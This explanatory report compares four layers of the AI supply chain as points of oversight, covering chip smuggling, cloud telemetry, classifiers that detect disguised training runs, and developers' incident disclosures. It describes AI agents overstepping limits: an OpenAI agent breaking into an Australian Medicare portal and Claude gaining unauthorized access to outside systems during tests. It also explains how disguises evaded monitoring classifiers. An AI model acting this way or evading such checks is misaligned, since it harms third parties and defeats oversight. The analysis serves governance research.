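# Comparing chips, cloud providers, AI developers and model APIs as points of AI oversight

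## What are the layers of the AI supply chain, and by what criteria are they compared?

Advanced artificial intelligence reaches its users through a chain of companies. Some sell the specialized chips that AI needs, some install those chips in data centers and rent them out, some train models on them, and some let customers send requests to a finished model over the internet. A government that wants to know who is building or using powerful AI, or to stop someone from doing so, can place legal duties on any of these companies.

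Oversight duties can apply at four layers of the AI supply chain: chip sellers, cloud operators, developers and model API providers. A cloud operator rents out computing power ("compute") remotely. A developer trains models on its own chips or rented ones. A model API provider runs a model on servers it controls or rents, and answers requests that customers' software sends through an application programming interface (API). Companies at different layers know different things about their customers and can withhold different things from them, so a duty that works at one layer may achieve little at another.

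### From chip to answer

Supplying Claude, the American company Anthropic's family of models, involves all four layers. The first is AI chips, processors designed for the large parallel calculations needed to train and run a model. Anthropic (2026) said, in announcing a supply agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom, that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

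Different companies usually design and manufacture such a chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Whoever sells the finished chips has the list of buyers.

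The chips then go into a data center, where the cloud operator supplies power, cooling and network connections. The operator physically holds the chips, and its billing records show how many each customer used and for how long. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the Nvidia chips involved. Anthropic's software spreads work across these chips and clouds to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier, so no single operator necessarily has a full record of Anthropic's computing.

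Anthropic trains the model on the rented chips by running vast amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. Engineers measure the size of the job in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) calculates that 10^26 FLOP would take at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 60 days at 40% of their top speed. Each chip would perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At $5 per chip-hour, the paper puts the cost at $350 million or more.

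The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used it as a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Developers that crossed it had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but compute thresholds are still a common way to decide which developers a rule should cover.

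When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights and sells access to the model instead.

Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies at once. They cite 2021 estimates that inference made up 80 to 90% of AI computing at Nvidia's customers and at Amazon's cloud. By contrast, most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These figures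 can both be right, since the older estimates cover a whole market rather than one frontier developer. The older estimates suggest that a cloud operator looking for large training runs has to distinguish them from a much larger amount of inference.

Customers can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through the model services of the three big cloud providers: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry. The API provider receives each request and holds the customer's account details. The end user has only the questions and answers, and often has no account with the provider. A business that builds Claude into its own product may serve thousands of users through a single account. By April 2026, more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude.

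Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are one way to find out who is behind an account. Banks must already verify who a customer is, and often who owns the customer, before or while serving them. A government could ask the same of a company that sells chips, rents them out or sells access to a model.

### One company, several layers

Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells access to them, so it operates in all four layers. Other companies are also expanding into more layers. Anthropic is co-designing its own inference chip, reportedly to be made by Samsung, and joins Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google in developing custom chips, according to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*.

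Anthropic has a commercial reason to set up its own data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own need for compute first. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion, citing the amended filing. The company is now setting up the data centers under a program named Anthropic Direct, although Forlini notes that outside partners will still secure the sites and power, manage the facilities and lease the compute to Anthropic.

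It is therefore risky to define a layer by naming companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud operators secure systems, keep records, verify customers and enforce rules, and it defines an operator by what it does. The definition includes companies that supply compute only to themselves, so that an AI company cannot escape a rule by labeling its usage internal. It excludes services that offer only ready-made models. Under this approach, Amazon is a cloud operator when it rents Trainium chips to Anthropic and a model API provider when it sells Claude through Bedrock.

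Regulating cloud operators is appealing partly because governments otherwise depend on what AI companies report about themselves, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable. But when the operator and the developer are the same company, the operator's report on its customer is also self-reporting, however the two roles are defined.

### Two earlier comparisons

Researchers have not rated the four layers side by side, but two existing comparisons come close. Sastry and colleagues pointed to four properties of computing hardware as reasons a government might regulate AI through it rather than through the other things that go into a model.

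Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster for training a leading model is hard to hide, since it contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, people can go on copying a published dataset or algorithm for almost nothing after the publisher deletes the original. Hardware is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and compare their speed, memory and bandwidth, while nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent. The last property is supply-chain concentration, which means that a few suppliers dominate key steps. The examples cited are TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, which has a share of more than 90% in the design of data center GPUs.

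They then rated four inputs to training, and the trained model that results, on each property:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

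Compute ranks first on every criterion. The trained model is rated high for concentration, presumably because few organizations can produce a leading one, but copies are hard to find and its capabilities are hard to measure. The ratings are broad judgments on a three-grade scale, and several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues themselves raise the concern that these ties could tilt the paper toward the interests of AI developers, and they call the suspicion healthy.

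A bigger difficulty in comparing layers is that the ratings apply to things such as compute and the trained model, which two layers can control on very different terms. A chip seller can exclude a customer from compute only until delivery, while a cloud operator can do so on any day of the contract, yet the same "high" rating covers both. Similarly, the rating for the trained model does not distinguish a developer deciding whether to release its weights from an API provider deciding whether to serve a customer.

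Heim and Egan addressed the hardware half of this problem in a comment to the US Commerce Department. At the time, American export controls barred Chinese entities from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them in someone else's data center. They compared the control that a government keeps in each case:

| Control over | Sold chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Yes for the first export, but no direct control over resale | Yes, by location or jurisdiction, with sufficient checks on users |
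| End user | Limited to the first sale | Possible, through continuing KYC checks |
| End use | None once sold | Possible, because the volume of use indicates the scale of a project |
| Later adjustment | None once exported | High, with changes or restrictions in real time |

Rented compute rates best in every row, but the comparison is a little uneven. The column for chips describes controls as they stood in 2023, while much of the column for rented compute describes what operators could do under a KYC scheme that Heim and Egan were urging the department to set up as an alternative to a blanket ban on renting to China. "None" is also slightly too strong for chips. Heim and Egan acknowledge in footnotes that a government that discovers an illegal resale can still impose sanctions, and that researchers were working on mechanisms inside the chip that might one day restrict its use. For rented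 compute, operators can tell how big a project is from the volume of computing, but not what it is for. Customers can misstate the purpose, and operators find it difficult to check.

Despite these reservations, the basic contrast holds. Chip sellers give up the chips they sell, while cloud providers keep the chips they rent out. But the table covers only two of the four layers, leaving out developers and model API providers.

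### Five tests

Taken together, the two comparisons supply most of what is needed to judge all four layers. Adding timing and legal reach gives five criteria, each with a test that applies to any layer:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Can a company at this layer tell that a given AI activity is taking place, how large it is and who is behind it? |
| Denial of access | Can the company refuse a given user, and can it take back access it has already granted? |
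| Timing | Can the company act before a model has been trained, or only afterwards? |
| Number of parties | How many companies must a government regulate to cover nearly all of the activity? |
| Reach | How far does one country's rule bind companies and people outside its territory? |

The visibility criterion combines detectability and quantifiability with Heim and Egan's rows on the end user and the end use. These belong together because a regulator can rarely act on one alone. For example, a satellite image of a data center doesn't identify its customers, and knowing a customer's name isn't enough to tell whether that customer has crossed 10^26 FLOP.

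Denial of access combines excludability, the ability to refuse access in the first place, with revocability, the ability to adjust or withdraw it later. The difference is clearest for a chip seller, which can refuse to sell to a buyer but cannot take back a chip after selling it.

Neither table includes timing as a criterion. It comes from a separate argument by Sastry and colleagues that rules on how models are used cannot contain the most severe risks without rules on how they are developed. A company that can intervene during training has options that are no longer available once copies of the weights are circulating.

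Supply-chain concentration matters in practice because it affects how many parties a rule must cover, but market share is only a rough guide to that number. If one company has 90% of a market, a rule on that company alone leaves 10% of the supply uncovered, and someone avoiding the rule would turn to those other suppliers. Nvidia's share of GPUs also excludes the Trainium chips and TPUs on which Anthropic trains Claude.

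Reach is broader than Heim and Egan's row on countries, which covers only which countries a supplier can shut out. Reach also includes whose law the supplier has to obey. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two grounds on which a state can claim authority over a data center. A state can claim it on the basis of territory if the data center is in the country, or nationality if the company that operates it is headquartered there, wherever the data center is.

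The difference is large in practice. In a sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value, which was used as a stand-in for computing capacity. The figures are rough because projects with no identified operator made up 36% of the value. A legal claim also does not guarantee control. Two or three governments may claim authority over the same building, and which one prevails depends on its power to enforce its claim, existing agreements between states, and whether the operator cooperates.

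## What can chip sellers and cloud operators see?

A chip seller learns about a customer mostly from the order, which shows who is buying, how many chips, which model, and where the first shipment will go. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies such as Supermicro, which build servers and sell them to AI companies and cloud operators, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Nvidia often negotiates large orders with both the server maker and the buyer, but on smaller orders each company in the chain may know only its own customer.

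American law gives sellers little reason to look further. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls on AI chips, relies largely on exporters to screen buyers and report suspicious orders. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. BIS can also fine a company that did not know of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist argue that companies therefore benefit from knowing as little as possible about who ends up with the chips, as long as they make the checks the law requires. Nvidia, however, has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

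### Chips that go missing

Journalists at The Information reported that a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million, and went to a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian company with its own website and rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China. The seller's records would have shown the correct quantity, model and first destination, but the wrong buyer.

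The number of smuggled chips is a rough measure of how much sellers miss. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

They reached these figures with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range and collects the results. The simulation covered two routes:

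- **Small vendors.** Between 38 and 150 vendors each sell 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The number of vendors comes from press reports of about 70 sellers who openly advertised banned chips.
- **Cloud companies acting as fronts.** Between one and ten companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on 40 to 99% of them.

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that small vendors were the only major route, a 20% chance that both routes were in use, and a 5% chance that the whole picture was wrong. To see where the median comes from, suppose 75 vendors each sold 130 chips a month, with both figures near the middle of their ranges. Together they would sell 117,000 chips a year.

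The high end of the range for monthly sales is nearly 60 times the low end, so most of the uncertainty comes from that figure. Grunewald and Fist also acknowledge that they thought more about how smuggling could succeed than about how it could fail, which would make the estimate too high. But their previous estimate looks much too low. In October 2023 they gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort.

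*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a newer estimate from April 2026. It estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. This figure is not directly comparable with the CNAS median, which counts chips smuggled in a single year. Epoch's estimate covers all smuggling through 2025 and measures computing power, so one newer chip can count as several H100s.

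Epoch AI used two methods. The first started with a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents before adjustment, and adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and for unreported cases. The second combined the number of vendors with the size of their sales. The two results overlap substantially, but the vendor method reuses parts of the CNAS estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation of that estimate.

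Trade statistics can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although customs figures from two countries can disagree for other reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, also used records available outside the chip trade. It drew on Chinese government documents, trade data and corporate filings to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users.

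Criminal cases cover fewer chips but in more detail. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) counts four US federal cases since 2025 that follow the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), a Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

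An order like that looks odd before any chips ship, so some of the smuggling in the estimates reflects sellers' failure to ask questions, not a lack of information. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

Finding the chips after delivery is harder, even for a seller that tries. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if no chips are missing, Nvidia could confirm this only by sending people to check.

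Grunewald and Fist propose requiring owners to report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location abroad within three months. The reports would include serial numbers, so the government's record would continue past the first sale. A smuggler would presumably not file a report, but if investigators found a chip in China, they could use its serial number to identify the last declared owner.

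Location checks, one of several proposed on-chip controls, would let a seller or regulator estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to servers around the world (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A check could show that a chip had left its declared country, but not who was using it or for what. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the result.

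### Five kinds of cloud data

Cloud operators don't have to search for their chips, and they collect data on them for ordinary business reasons such as billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six operators, large and small, and interviewed people in the industry. They sorted the data into five kinds:

| Kind of data | Examples | Already collected? | How easily can a customer falsify it? |
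|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Easily, for much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Possible in part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node (a single machine) | How busy the chips and their memory are | By some operators, with existing tools | Possible in part, probably at a cost in speed |
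| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable, since operators normally cannot inspect it |

Billing data is the most reliable of the five. A customer who needs 20,000 chips for two months has to order and pay for them, and the chip-hours set an upper limit on the size of any training run. The limit alone does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained several small ones or served a finished model to the public.

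Cluster and node data help distinguish large training runs from other workloads. During a large training run, tens of thousands of chips are busy almost constantly, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic passes to or from the internet. Heim and colleagues learned from six interviews with operators that many already collect this kind of information to make their services run better.

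Identity checks are a weak spot because customers can give false names or sign up through front companies. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the customer. An operator could hardly do this for every account, but it could focus on the very few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. Routine checks are not enough for these customers, because a front company with a website, an office and $120 million, like the one behind the Malaysian order, can satisfy many of them.

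### Why operators do not see code, data or purpose

By design, operators normally cannot read what their customers run. They promise not to access customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster working or comply with the law. They also track which employees gain access and whether they were authorized. These limits matter to AI developers because model weights and training methods are among their most valuable assets, and their cloud operator may also be a competitor.

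These limits rule out some checks a regulator might want. Executive Order 14110, for example, had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. An operator could have measured the size of such a training run but could not have told whether the customer was using biological sequences or ordinary text. Operators also cannot confirm that a developer carried out a particular safety test.

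Even if operators read a customer's code, they could not reliably tell what the model is for. A company can train a model for one use and sell it for another, and much of the code would be the same either way. Operators can ask customers to declare what they are doing and check the answer against the pattern of activity. This might expose a customer who claims to be forecasting the weather while training a language model, but it cannot show what the customer intends to do with the model.

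Confidential computing could allow some of these checks without opening the customer's files. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides code and data from the operator and can produce a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use that statement to prove that it had run a certain test, or had left a certain dataset out of training, without disclosing anything else. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel data center processors already have the necessary hardware.

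Confidential computing is not ready to support regulation on its own. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these uses in commercial data centers, and that proofs about training had been studied less than proofs about finished models. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government. The customer decides what to disclose, so unless the law requires a proof, confidential computing mostly reduces what the operator can see.

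### Recognizing a training run

Without access to the code, an operator has to infer the type of work from its physical effects. Heim and colleagues cite earlier software that told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but they raise several doubts about using it in practice. The researchers who tested it had mostly run the jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

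*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) addresses the question of deception directly. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. The readings contain none of the customer's code or data, and taking them doesn't measurably slow the work. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to decide whether a GPU was training a model.

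This should work because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. During inference, a model performs only a forward pass, in which the input travels through the network and produces an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A developer can spread out this extra computation or do less of it, but cannot train the model without it.

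The experiment comprised 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other tasks such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised as something else. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across all runs. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it without data from one GPU model and then tested it on undisguised work on that model, accuracy never fell below 99%.

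Disguised training gave a much wider range of results. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on but often missed new ones. In the last round, they devised disguises with access to the classifier's inner workings, and its detection rate before retraining fell as low as 6%. After retraining on other disguises from that round, it still detected only 43 to 87% of the ones it had not seen.

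The classifier did much better on jobs that used several GPUs at once, catching at least 99.6% of unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, which gives an evader more to hide. This is encouraging for large training runs, which need many chips working together. However, no machine in the experiment had more than eight GPUs, while a leading training run uses tens of thousands.

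The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. Customers who rent chips don't control the software that takes the readings, so an honest operator can trust them. But an operator that trains its own models, as Google does, can falsify the readings to conceal that training unless the hardware prevents tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp tried to remove the need to trust the operator. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured its power draw ten million times a second. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI tasks with 97% accuracy. They had 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks, and another 680 of disguised training.

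Their results on disguised training resemble those of Rahman and Tajdari. The classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises, even when it had not seen that disguise before. For the fourth, detection ranged from 48 to 88%. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a disguise that nobody has thought of. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full training of the same model.

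| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The GPU's own sensors | A probe on the power cables |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs per machine | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 1,610 five-second recordings |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, inference or non-AI; ordinary work only) |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
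| Main requirement | Readings that nobody can falsify | Physical access to the hardware |

The probe suits an inspector who does not trust the operator, but it would probably require continuous monitoring on site. A cloud operator watching its own customers can use the built-in sensors, which are cheaper and already in place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had judged that it would probably be difficult to classify work from measures such as power use if a well-resourced state was trying to hide that work. The two experiments give some reason for more optimism, though neither involved a state or a large cluster.

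### How many alarms would be right?

An accuracy of 98% can still produce mostly false alarms when training runs are rare. Suppose that an operator has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, all of them large. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a recall of 98.9%, meaning that it caught that share of real training, and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, meaning that it wrongly flagged that share of everything else. Applied once to each job, it would give:

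- True alarms: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about one in four, would be right. In the experiment, about 97% of alarms were right, but more than half of the runs were training. If all 100 training runs were as well disguised as the hardest case, the operator would catch about 43 of them and still have 303 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be right.

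Filtering by cluster size helps because it removes most of the innocent jobs before the classifier examines them. Billing data already shows which customers have enough chips to train a large model in a reasonable time, and it is the data that customers find hardest to falsify. Suppose that 9,500 of the 9,900 other jobs run on clusters that are too small. The classifier then has 500 jobs to consider:

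| | All jobs | Large clusters only |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs examined | 10,000 | 500 |
| Training runs among them | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | 303 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 89% |

Nearly nine in ten alarms are now correct, although the classifier itself has not improved. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter, followed by identity checks and a declaration from each remaining customer about its work. The operator would use the classifier to check the declaration and investigate further if the result was unclear.

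The example assumes that the error rates would hold on large clusters, which nobody has tested. The large jobs that survive the filter might also be harder to classify than the average job. Rahman and Tajdari scored their classifier on 30-second stretches of readings, but a large training run lasts for weeks, so an operator could wait for many suspicious stretches before raising an alarm. However, a job mistaken for training once may well be mistaken for it repeatedly. The operator can also change the classifier's threshold for flagging a job. A regulator searching for secret training would probably accept more false alarms than a company worried about losing customers.

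### Work split among operators

A customer can divide a large job among several accounts or operators, so that no single operator sees its full size. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026) that detecting this is "probably both feasible and practical". They reason that splitting or disguising a job does not reduce the computing it needs, so the total will still be large if someone can add up the customer's jobs across operators.

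To add up a customer's jobs across cloud operators, the operators would have to verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using codes in place of names to protect privacy. The body would then look for jobs by the same customer that together exceed the legal threshold, or that use computing power fast enough to reach it within a few years. Operators already collect most of the technical data. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would all need to take part.

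*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more cautious, warning that detection will be challenging unless operators share information. Seferis and Fist assume that operators will share it, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. They also say their method would fail if there were a way to train the parts of a large model with almost no communication between them. When they wrote, researchers had shown training with much less communication than usual, but only for models far smaller than the leading ones.

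Seferis and Fist support their proposal with an argument and algorithms, but they did not test it on real cloud records. To catch the pieces of a divided job, they suggest examining jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. This would weaken the filter that limits false alarms, because many more innocent jobs would reach the classifier. They consider the extra inspections acceptable because they expect fewer than ten operators to be able to host the largest training runs and few customers to be able to afford them.

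Matching jobs across operators also depends on customer identity data, the least reliable data that operators hold. If a customer signs up with each operator through a different front company, the central body will see several unrelated customers unless someone has traced who owns the companies.

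## What can AI developers and model API providers see?

An AI developer knows what went into a training run, whereas a cloud operator can measure the run without finding out. The developer chooses the training data and runs the safety tests, and its staff use the model before any customer can. Regulators learn about most of this only if the developer tells them or the law gives them a way to check.

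Internal use matters more now that developers run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. To a cloud operator, an agent's work looks much like any other inference. The developer can keep a transcript of every step, but has to review it to know what it contains.

### A breach that took 83 days to report

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got the Medicare portal's server to run its commands without a password.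 It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
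| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 9 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach but apparently did not know about it. Its staff found the breach while looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to report known incidents would not have shortened this delay, but a duty to review transcripts promptly might have.

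OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

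The government caused the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff checked it once a day and then needed several days to confirm the vulnerability. A reporting duty therefore also needs a recipient who is ready to act on the report.

Anthropic also had trouble searching its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff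 noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident of similar severity. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was discovered because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to someone else.

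### What outside reviewers learn

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

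A regulator relying on the public report would therefore have viewed the monitoring too favorably. The METR reviewers were not fully independent of Anthropic, because they worked only from its internal report and it had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during its review of the draft.

METR had much more direct access to the evidence in a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But readers saw less of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted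 evidence.

Assessments of AI developers' internal systems can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of their internal agents, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic also used its own model Mythos 5 to compare a draft of its August risk assessment with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the output described the draft as largely faithful but included an objection that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic published the objection. This method is useful for searching many records, but a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent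 reviewer.

Anthropic arguably deserves some credit for what it disclosed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the company disclosed much that it did not have to, assuming that it did not leave out the worst. The disclosures included an episode in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Outsiders cannot tell from the public version whether the worst was left out. A regulator with a legal right to read the unredacted report could check this more fully, and the company would not have to reveal trade secrets to its competitors. Even then, the regulator would depend on what the company had recorded and managed to find.

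### How API providers use what they see

A model API provider can read every prompt and output, which chip sellers and cloud operators normally cannot, though it may know little about how another company trained the model. It also has payment details and network data, such as the internet address and time of each request. The provider cannot see this information when customers download a model and run it themselves.

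A large provider handles too many requests for people to read, so it uses classifiers to search the requests for signs of misuse, such as prompts that ask for instructions for a cyberattack. But some misuse is visible only across many requests, and to find it the provider has to work out which accounts are linked.

The best-documented example is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms prohibited this use.

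| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the activity to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replacements for politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
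| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

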